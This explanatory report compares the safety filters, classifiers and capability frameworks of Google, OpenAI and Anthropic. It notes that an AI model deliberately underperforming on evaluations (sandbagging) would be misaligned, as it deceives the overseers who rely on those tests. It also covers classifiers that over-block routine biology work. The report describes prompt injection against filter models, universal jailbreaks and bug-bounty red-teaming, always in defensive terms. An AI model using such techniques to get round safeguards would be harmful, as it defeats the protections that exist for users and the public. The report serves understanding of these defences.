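The adjustable filters are the easiest tool to add because they need only a few lines in the request. They and system instructions are the only tools for which the overview lists no extra cost or delay. Saving developers effort, money or time is therefore a weak argument for leaving the filters off.

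A developer can use Gemini as a filter by sending content to a second, usually cheaper, Gemini model such as Flash or Flash-Lite. The developer writes the policy, and the second model decides whether the content complies. It can check user input, tool results and the main model's output, including images, audio and video. A bank could use it to stop its chatbot from recommending a competitor's mortgage or inventing an interest rate, neither of which falls into the harm categories.

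Each check is another paid request. An application that screens both the prompt and the answer makes three calls to Gemini for every question instead of one. The developer can run the prompt check while the main model is writing, but the answer check can't finish until the answer is complete.

Google describes false negatives with this method as "extremely rare" but gives no figure. There is some reason to doubt this, because the filter is itself a Gemini model following written instructions. Google warns elsewhere in the overview that Gemini may not follow its instructions and that attackers may succeed with prompt injection. A hostile message could therefore contain one passage aimed at the main model and another telling the filter model to approve it, though the attacker would still have to fool both models.

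Model Armor is a separate Google Cloud service that screens prompts before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user. It checks for jailbreaks and prompt injection, harmful content, sensitive data, malware and unsafe web links. Its prompt checks fill the main gap in the cloud platform's adjustable filters. It also works with applications on other companies' clouds, so a business using several providers could apply the same rules to all of them. Google aims it at large organisations and charges for it.

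DLP has a narrower purpose. It can replace a customer's card number with a placeholder before the message reaches Gemini, or check an answer for personal details before the user sees it. It would do little to stop a request for weapon-making instructions unless the developer had blocked the particular words used.

Google recommends combining the adjustable filters, system instructions, DLP and a second Gemini model when a developer expects deliberate misuse. This is reasonable for a company with a security team, but it helps much less when a hobbyist or small business copies a code sample and publishes a chatbot the same day. These developers are the least likely to read the overview, and their applications depend most on the default.

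### The Gemini app

Users of the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot, have no equivalent settings. Google offers the same models through the app and the API, but it also develops the app, so it decides how much filtering to apply there.

This fits Google's first reason fairly well, because whoever builds an application chooses its configuration, whether that's Google or one of its customers. It fits the second reason less well. The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" among the measures that reduce the model's risks, but doesn't specify which products have these filters or how strict they are. If the Gemini app is one of them, Google has decided that its own chatbot needs more than the model's inherent safety, even though it relies on that safety by default for other companies' chatbots.

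## What does Google block whatever the developer chooses?

Even when a developer leaves every adjustable filter off, Google blocks CSAM and some personal data on all Gemini models. It says it also always protects against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, has further checks for biological and cyber misuse that run while the model is working. Google lifts the cyber restrictions for vetted security specialists, but ordinary developers can't turn them off.

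### The fixed filters and what triggers them

| Protection | What triggers it | What it checks | Code the application receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Usually CSAM | Prompts and answers | PROHIBITED_CONTENT |
| Sensitive personal information | Data such as bank account numbers and national IDs | Answers | SPII |
| Built-in core protections | Severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | Prompts and answers | No separate code for cyberattacks or weapons |
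| Citation filter | Text that appears to copy an existing source | Answers | RECITATION |

The prohibited content filter may cover more than CSAM. Google Cloud says the filter's code "usually" means CSAM but doesn't list the other possibilities. If Google rejects a prompt for another reason, the application may receive only "OTHER" or "unspecified".

The personal information filter can block legitimate output. For example, an accounting application might ask Gemini to write an invoice that includes the firm's own bank details. The filter may block these as a leak, even though the firm wants its customers to see them, and the developer has no threshold to relax. The developer could instead ask Gemini for a placeholder and replace it with the real details afterwards.

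Google is less clear about how its core protections work. In its Firebase guide, it says that they are always active and "can't be modified or disabled". But the guide's list of fixed filters includes only those for prohibited content and personal information, and Google doesn't explain whether a classifier, the model's training or both protect against cyberattacks and weapons. It doesn't clarify this in its cloud documentation either, where it describes "the default model and non-configurable filters" together as a general safety net.

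No safety setting turns off a trained refusal either, so "always active" could be true of a model that has no separate classifier for cyberattacks. The evidence that separate classifiers exist is better for Argon.

Google also doesn't publish the boundary between the core protections and the adjustable "dangerous content" category, which includes weapons too. The developer of a hunting app might turn that category off to let the app discuss ammunition, but can't tell from the documentation how detailed a question has to be before the core protections apply.

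### Copied text

The citation filter checks whether answers reproduce existing material. It can stop an answer as a safety classifier can, but it isn't one because it doesn't score harm. According to Google Cloud, it also provides citations for source material.

A request for the full lyrics of a popular song might trigger Google's recitation filter, even if the lyrics are harmless. The harm thresholds don't affect this filter, so a developer who keeps seeing the RECITATION code would do better to change the request, perhaps by asking for a summary.

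### How a model's abilities determine its safeguards

For the most severe harms, Google bases its safeguards on what each model can do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), first published in May 2024, sets out the process. The framework's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are the minimum abilities a model would need to create a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no protection.

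Three CCLs concern misuse:

- **CBRN weapons**: the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- **Cyber**: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on that scale.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result. Google calls this level exploratory.

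In each case Google measures the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. A model could add a lot of harm by correcting a determined person's mistakes at each stage, but would add little if it only repeated what that person could find in a library.

Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations on a new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets an alert threshold for each CCL, meant to give warning before a model reaches the CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, internal and external experts assess how close it is to the CCL, and Google draws up a response plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies.

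If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google develops safeguards for that ability and tests them, partly by having people try to break them. It then estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It also writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the release would be acceptably safe. An internal governance body must accept the residual risk before the model goes to outside users. Google may revise the assessment after release if it learns of incidents.

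The framework doesn't require a classifier. It lists measures Google may use, including safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection, user verification and rewards for reporting flaws. It sets no maximum failure rate, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The CCLs therefore commit Google to a review process, through which it chooses the safeguards.

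Google also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protection, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is partly reasonable, because blocking an answer does less good when another chatbot will give it. But if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. Google acknowledges part of the problem in the framework, where it says some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

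### What changed in version 3.1

In version 3.0 of the framework, dated 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. That left less extreme dangers below the formal thresholds. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to cover some of them.

| Level | What it marks | What Google does |
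|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may be approaching a CCL | Assesses how close it is and draws up a response plan |
| TCL, new in version 3.1 | A risk of significant harm | Applies proportionate safeguards and reviews the residual risk |
| CCL | A heightened risk of severe harm | Applies safeguards, reviews the residual risk and writes a safety case |

The CBRN TCL covers a model that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". For example, a model might help someone carry out a chemical attack on one building but be little help with a mass-casualty weapon. Google says it already applied some safeguards before models reached a CCL, but a model that reaches the TCL now triggers a formal review.

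Google didn't add a TCL for cyber, so the alert threshold is still the only formal level below the CCL for cyber misuse. The only other TCL concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, which has little to do with filtering users' requests.

### The safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Google said it could not rule out that Argon had reached its biological and cyber thresholds, which is a weaker claim than saying that it had. Developers are often in this position, because nobody can test the biological threshold by letting a novice build a weapon. Google has to infer the danger from safer tests, and a model might do badly on those for reasons other than a lack of ability, for example because it recognises the test and holds back. The biological and chemical part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check for this "evaluation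 awareness and deliberate underperformance".

When tests don't clearly show whether a model has crossed the threshold, it is safer to protect it as if it had. If Google does this unnecessarily, some users lose answers they should have had, but if it wrongly assumed the model was below the threshold, it would release a dangerous model with weak protection.

Google described Argon's protections in a blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Two accounts of them are Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, from an Italian technology news site, and Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, from a company that sells safety filters for AI applications. Both describe three layers that work in real time, in addition to the model's training:

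1. Smaller models screen the request together with the earlier conversation.
2. Probes read Argon's internal activity for signs of dangerous knowledge, which helps with requests that look harmless on the surface.
3. A monitor follows the work as it proceeds and can stop it partway through.

Future AGI ties these layers to biological and cyber misuse in particular. They probably wouldn't stop an insult or a sexually explicit story, which Google leaves to the model's training and the adjustable filters.

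Screening the whole conversation helps detect harmful requests split into innocent-looking steps. Future AGI considers Gemini weak against such requests outside Argon's biological and cyber screening. Future AGI would benefit if developers agreed, since it has a product to sell them, but its reasoning is sound because a classifier that doesn't receive the earlier steps can't identify where they are leading.

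*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives background on the second layer. It tests probes for detecting cyber misuse and pairs them with prompted classifiers, which need more compute and can be reserved for cases where the probe's result is uncertain. The research informed the probes that Google uses in its public Gemini products.

The paper studies only input monitoring and leaves probes on the model's outputs for future work. An input probe can stop a request before Gemini writes anything, but it may miss an apparently innocent prompt that leads to a harmful answer. Argon's third layer is better placed to catch such cases.

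### How well do Argon's safeguards work?

Google's safety report describes two tests of the safeguards. Coverage is the share of harmful requests they catch across a subject, and Google evaluates it for cyber and CBRN. Robustness is how well they hold up when skilled people try to get past them, and Google evaluates it for cyber and for chemical and biological harm. A safeguard can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, one that blocks 990 of 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests has excellent coverage of ordinary requests, but it would hardly slow down an attacker who knew a method of rewording that gets all 1,000 through.

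Future AGI reports Google's headline result that Argon's violations on a set of adversarial prompts fell by nearly half compared with earlier Gemini models. That is a real improvement, but like the changes on Google's model cards, the figure doesn't include the underlying rate. The rate could have fallen from 40% to about 20%, or from 2% to about 1%. Future AGI presents the figure as evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests better, so it mostly reflects Argon's training and provides little information about the three layers around it.

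Punto Informatico also reports that Google blocks more CBRN prompts on Argon than on earlier models. That alone doesn't show whether the extra blocked prompts came from people seeking weapons or from chemistry students.

The most precise figure concerns prompt injection. Punto Informatico reports that Argon follows the hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases. Future AGI describes the same figure as the success rate "across 15 adaptive attempts" on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These descriptions could mean quite different things. If attackers succeed 0.7% of the time when they have 15 tries, a single try works even less often. If each try succeeds 0.7% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

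1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁵ ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

Future AGI's wording suggests the first, more reassuring reading. Either way, the result concerns attacks on an honest user of Gemini, so it can't show how well Argon's safeguards would stop a user who wants to build a weapon.

### The first release and the Fairwind programme

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 but didn't release it to everyone. Google's blog announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". An AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), said Google was withholding its most powerful model from the public for now.

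The first users were selected cyber defenders in Fairwind, Google's trusted access programme, and they had fewer restrictions than the public would later get. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they got the model without its *cyber* guardrails. The headline of Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) suggests that Google removed every safeguard. Zorz's narrower description is more plausible, because cyber defenders don't need help with pathogens to repair software.

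Defenders have good reason to want this access. To fix a flaw, a security team often has to find it and show that an attacker could exploit it, and a cyber classifier may block those steps. According to Kovacs, Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Giving defenders the model first also lets them repair some flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them.

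The head start lasted only about two weeks. On 13 October, Google made Argon generally available to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app and to developers through the Gemini API and AI Studio. Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws, but probably not enough for every hospital to install the fixes, so the public version's cyber safeguards still had to provide most of the protection after that. Google widened access to Fairwind at the same time, so specialists can still use the programme for work that the public safeguards would block.

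The staged release fits the Frontier Safety Framework, which lists user verification as a possible safeguard and treats small private releases as less risky than public ones. With Fairwind members, Google relies more on knowing who the user is and less on judging each request. But anyone who steals a member's account might get the less restricted model, so vetting has to cover an organisation's security as well as its intentions.

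### What an ordinary developer can change on Argon

Argon accepts the same adjustable safety settings as other current Gemini models, and under Google's general rule they are off by default. None of these settings controls the biological and cyber safeguards. Google doesn't say outright that the three real-time layers are among the core protections that nobody can disable, but the evidence suggests they are. Google lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms it permanently covers, and no adjustable category is specifically for cyber or biological misuse. Security teams would also have had little need for Fairwind if developers could turn off the cyber safeguards themselves.

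Developers have some indirect control because they choose the model. According to Future AGI, the three layers protect only requests that go to Argon. An application that sends difficult questions to Argon and easy ones to the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore has different protection for each. The difference is less concerning because a less capable model can give an attacker less help. But if a company tests its application only on Argon, the results may not apply to the rest of its traffic.

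If a developer builds a fiction-writing tool on Argon and sets every category to OFF, no harm filter checks insults, sex scenes or violent dialogue, and only the model's own judgement limits them. The cyber safeguards can still stop a user's request for working attack code, even if it is for a thriller. Google will also block CSAM in any story, and the citation filter may interrupt a long passage copied from a published novel.

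The developer can choose whether to filter harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. The filter for dangerous content is only partly optional, because Google keeps permanent protections against the worst cases. For biological and cyber misuse on Argon, Google itself decides what to block and offers exceptions to people it has vetted, which is much closer to Anthropic's approach than Gemini's default settings suggest.

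## Why does OpenAI offer one classifier as an option and impose others?

OpenAI relies mostly on its models' training and on developers to handle ordinary offensive content, and developers can choose whether to use its free moderation tool. It imposes classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where it thinks its models could help someone cause severe harm. The optional and compulsory systems detect different content, so a developer who screens every message with the free tool can still lose access to OpenAI's models.

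### The free moderation tool

OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint in 2022. Developers send it text, an image or both, and OpenAI returns an overall flag, plus a verdict and a score for each of 13 categories in six groups.

| Group | Categories | Checks images? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassment; harassment with threats | No |
| Hate | Hate; hate with threats | No |
| Illicit | Advice on illicit acts; the same with violence or weapons | No |
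| Self-harm | Promotion or depiction; stated intent; instructions | Yes |
| Sexual | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors | Only the first |
| Violence | Violence; graphic violence | Yes |

If a developer sends only an image, the text-only categories return a score of 0. A photograph of a racist poster would score 0 for hate without being checked for it.

The current model dates from September 2024 and is built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's general-purpose LLMs, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). This version added image checks and the two illicit categories. It scored 42% better than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal test in 40 languages, with the biggest gain in Telugu. That result shows improvement but not how often the tool is wrong, which independent tests can measure better.

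OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns developers that they may have to readjust their thresholds. Google's adjustable filters, by contrast, stay the same for each released model.

OpenAI doesn't require developers to use the endpoint. Its 2024 announcement and current guide both describe filtering as the developer's choice. Neither mentions an earlier rule requiring it, though that is only weak evidence that none existed.

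### Scores that arrive with the answer

Developers used to need a separate request to get moderation scores. A newer setting lets them get scores in the same request that generates an answer, with one set for the input and another for the output. As with the separate request, high scores don't block anything.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, partly because a good answer can trigger a flag. If a user asks for help with self-harm and the model declines and explains the dangers, the classifier may still flag the reply because of its subject. The scoring can also fail, and the application then gets an error instead of scores. A developer who treats a missing score as safe would then show the user an unchecked answer.

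In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that the setting can't stop a harmful input from reaching the model: "It doesn't protect you from OpenAI." A respondent recommends calling the standalone endpoint first, so that the application can reject the input before the model receives it.

Another developer in the thread has run a comment moderation tool for years, with several million requests, and has never had trouble with OpenAI. The tool makes the model answer with a single digit, and the developer suspects that bans depend on what the model writes rather than what users send. Relying on that is risky because OpenAI says its compulsory system sorts requests by risk.

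Even careful screening can miss some requests, because none of the 13 categories is specifically for biology or cybersecurity. A question about growing a virus more efficiently could score near 0 in all of them and still trigger OpenAI's compulsory checks.

### How the compulsory biology checks work

OpenAI first applied these checks to API customers with GPT-5, in August 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company sorts sensitive biological content into three levels:

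- **Weaponisation**: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual use**: practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, which could serve vaccine research as well as an attack.
- **Low-risk dual use**: general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to run an experiment.

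OpenAI trains the model to refuse all requests for weaponisation and to avoid detailed practical help with dual-use topics. Two classifiers also check the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. The first is a fast topic classifier that passes anything related to biology to the second, a slower reasoning model that classifies the content by level and determines whether the user may see it.

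OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6 in 2026. If the probes detect internal activity in the main model that suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI uses the probes for higher-risk cases and has to train them separately for each model. The reasoning model in the main system is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, one of OpenAI's open-weight safety models.

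OpenAI's response also depends on what the user or organisation has done before. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the whole answer until the extra checks finish, and the user sees none of it if it fails. OpenAI recommends that developers show a loading symbol so users don't mistake the delay for a broken application. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests gets an error and a warning, and usually has seven days to stop before it loses access.

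### Blocking one end user instead of everyone

All of an organisation's requests arrive through its own account, so OpenAI can't easily tell a malicious developer from an honest one with a malicious customer. Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 pupils and one of them keeps asking for help with a pathogen. If OpenAI can't identify that pupil, it may have to cut off the whole company.

Developers can solve this by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to that user's requests. OpenAI advises developers to create the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which produces a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. If OpenAI is confident that a user has broken its rules, it can reject all of that user's future requests.

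Safety identifiers are optional, but when OpenAI released GPT-5, it warned that it might revoke access for developers who receive repeated harmful biology requests and still decline to add identifiers. It also said it might require payment or identity details before granting access.

The method depends on the developer's cooperation. A blocked pupil could open a new account and get a new identifier, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. A dishonest developer could invent a new identifier for every request, though OpenAI looks for signs of developers trying to evade its safeguards. A mistaken block is hard to undo, since OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier."

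### The cybersecurity checks

OpenAI introduced its cyber safeguards with Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and classifiers rerouted suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move from judging whole accounts to judging individual requests in most cases. It first extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

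The current API rules apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors traffic for suspicious activity and may suspend an organisation's access if it exceeds certain limits. Requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. If the developer uses safety identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. The suspension appears to last seven days, whereas in the biology process the organisation usually has seven days to stop.

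Customers with a ZDR agreement face an additional check that may block a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI can still suspend the user or organisation later. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats these customers differently, but immediate blocking makes sense because OpenAI can't review conversations it hasn't stored. The difference may be smaller in practice, since OpenAI's recent system cards describe monitors that block individual answers and don't say that this applies only to ZDR customers.

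OpenAI screens even ZDR customers' outputs for dangerous biological and chemical information and can act on what it finds, though it doesn't keep the outputs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the main model with a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. The model then refuses most dual-use cyber work that it would normally allow. A user's record can therefore lead to more refusals from the model itself as well as more classifier blocks.

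### What trusted access changes

OpenAI offers exceptions through two main programmes. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted organisations doing legitimate life-science work. Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak access, accepts individual security specialists as well as organisations. Individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. Both programmes allow some dual-use help that the classifiers would otherwise block, but OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous requests.

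Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders looser restrictions on a particular model and product. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to specialist models. Neither includes ZDR automatically, so a company that wants both looser restrictions and no stored data has to arrange them separately.

Defenders often write a small "proof-of-concept" attack to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a broader test of advanced cyber requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so the programme doesn't simply turn the safeguards off.

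The same figures show that defenders who haven't joined can get help finding and patching flaws, but Astra will rarely help them prove that a flaw is exploitable.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI decides which models need these checks under its Preparedness Framework, a policy similar to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The Critical threshold covers helping experts create new threats. For cybersecurity, OpenAI rates Astra as Critical because it can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

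In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. OpenAI says it has applied the same approach to cybersecurity. When it released GPT-5, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the biology threshold but treated it as High as a precaution. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is rated High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying the model has "our strongest safeguards yet".

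OpenAI monitors accounts as well as single messages because it expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help over weeks or months. A user who keeps coming back with the next problem is therefore more worrying than one dangerous answer, and a ban can interrupt the project even if a classifier missed the first few requests.

This reasoning applies much less to insults or sexual content, which don't bring a user closer to causing a catastrophe. OpenAI presents the moderation scores as a way for developers to enforce their own policies. It also expects the model's training to handle ordinary harms, and tests the model without external safeguards to check that it meets OpenAI's safety standard on its own.

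OpenAI adds more protection in its own products. In ChatGPT, for example, it limits what users under 18 can see. It can set such limits because it knows more about ChatGPT's users than about an outside developer's customers.

### Does the model need the extra classifiers?

Training alone works well on plainly harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra gave safe answers to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers would add little protection if attackers asked only direct questions.

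When tested with jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, however, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3%. OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so this figure greatly exaggerates how often the model would fail in normal use. Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts. Half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks.

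The clearest evidence for an external classifier comes from a cybersecurity experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the model's training did almost nothing to stop the attack. The original external safeguards cut the success rate to 10.0%, and OpenAI's strengthened version cut it to 0%.

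That result covers one attack that OpenAI had already studied. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

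Each layer can also block requests that the other misses. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio describes asking the model to help evade the screening of DNA orders. An early version with the biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests, although previous models had refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, every version refused every request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all even without classifiers. SecureBio argues that trained refusals still matter because attackers may bypass a classifier and trusted users may have it turned off.

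### How accurate are the compulsory classifiers?

OpenAI publishes test results for these classifiers in its system cards. The table below shows the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. Recall is the share of target content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| System | What it had to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 topic classifier | Anything related to biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
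| GPT-5 reasoning model | Weaponisation or high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 complete system | High-risk biology | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 complete system | High-risk cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not given |

A false alarm from the topic classifier does little harm because it only sends the conversation to the reasoning model, but a mistake by the reasoning model can block a legitimate answer. On OpenAI's test, for every 100 dangerous items, the reasoning model would catch about 84 and wrongly flag about 46 safe ones.

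OpenAI made that test deliberately hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. But precision was also low because OpenAI chose to tune the classifiers to catch as much dangerous content as possible, and it acknowledges that they will sometimes block safe uses.

The GPT-5.6 test combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples, all checked by specialists. OpenAI also reports recall separately for prompts and answers. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for answers and 80.6% overall. If OpenAI used the same conversations for all three figures and counts one as caught when either check flags it, the two checks mostly miss the same conversations, and checking prompts adds less than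 one percentage point to the recall from checking answers alone. Checking the prompt could still help stop a request earlier.

Stricter protection can block more harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests with safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from about 1%. The tests measured each model together with its classifiers, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

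### Complaints about blocked biology work

Some researchers say the checks interfere with routine work. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, user csernab reports frequent blocks since GPT-5.6 while debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. The block message begins "This content can't be shown" and suggests applying for Trusted Access.

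This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. OpenAI tested the model alone and found that GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. That seems to contradict csernab's account, but the wording of the message csernab received resembles OpenAI's description of its external checks. The model may therefore have become more likely to help while a classifier still blocked the result.

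Some blocks on researchers are also deliberate. OpenAI's examples of restricted dual-use help include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, which is normal work for a virologist. A block on ordinary debugging sounds more like a false positive than a deliberate restriction.

Someone who signed as "Smith" replied by directing csernab to the biology access programme, without saying whether the blocks were mistakes. csernab had already objected that the programme seemed to be open only in the United States, or hard for individuals to join. OpenAI describes it as a programme for organisations, which supports csernab's point about individuals.

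Users who think a block is wrong can try a narrower request or give feedback on the response. If clearly harmless work is blocked repeatedly, OpenAI asks them to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. Customers suspended under the cybersecurity rules can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. A biologist without an eligible institution may have no option except support, which reviews blocks after they happen but doesn't grant wider access.

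## How do Anthropic's always-on classifiers work, and what do they cost to run?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are fixed filters that block help with CBRN weapons. The company writes rules about what Claude may and may not help with, has an LLM produce examples of both, and trains classifiers on those examples. The first published version added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the January 2026 version adds about 1%. Computing cost is therefore no longer much of a reason for a provider to go without such a narrow classifier. Anthropic keeps the classifiers on because its safety policy ties them to a model's capabilities, and it exempts only customers it has vetted.

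### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic calls the rules a constitution, which lists forbidden and allowed topics in plain English. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the one used for chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most dangerous chemicals, and with evading controls on their sale. The list of allowed topics is much longer and includes school chemistry, cleaning products, common medicines, and the chemistry of fireworks and their colours.

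The allowed list also includes many crimes, such as building a gun, making a fake ID and planning a school shooting, because the classifier is meant to recognise only chemical weapons. If all its allowed examples were innocent, it might learn to block anything sinister. Claude's own training and Anthropic's other safeguards have to deal with the other crimes.

An LLM then used the rules to generate training data. It wrote requests on the topics in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers chose a model without safety training for this, since an ordinary one would refuse to write many of the forbidden examples. Another LLM removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and imitating known jailbreaks, and they added harmless questions from contractors.

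With this method, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by adding a rule and generating more examples, which is much faster than collecting real ones by hand. But invented conversations may differ from what users send. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

For the last step, the researchers trained existing Claude models further to act as classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Claude writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The answer classifier gave a new score after each token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through. It therefore had to predict from the text so far whether the whole answer would be harmful.

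Let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate after token *t*. A block is final, so in practice the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. But training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. The researchers used a mixture instead:

(1 − ω) · *p*ₜ + ω · max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

They raised ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier learned from every token at first and, by the end, was learning the rule it would follow in use.

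The classifier usually blocked answers before they revealed harmful information. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, harmful information got out before the block in 1.17% of cases.

### How well the first version worked

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

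The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the most successful participant answered six, even with all their reports combined.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so no company could have sold it. The bounty showed that a very strict classifier is hard to beat, which is a much weaker result than stopping attackers without refusing ordinary users.

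The researchers also ran a sample of the participants' prompts through different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Share of prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training only | About 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, but this is weak evidence of how it affects ordinary harmful requests, because participants wrote the prompts specifically to defeat the safeguards.

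The researchers then built a more practical version by training smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanding the allowed list and resetting the thresholds. This version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. On a large set of computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was too small to be statistically significant in that sample. It was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

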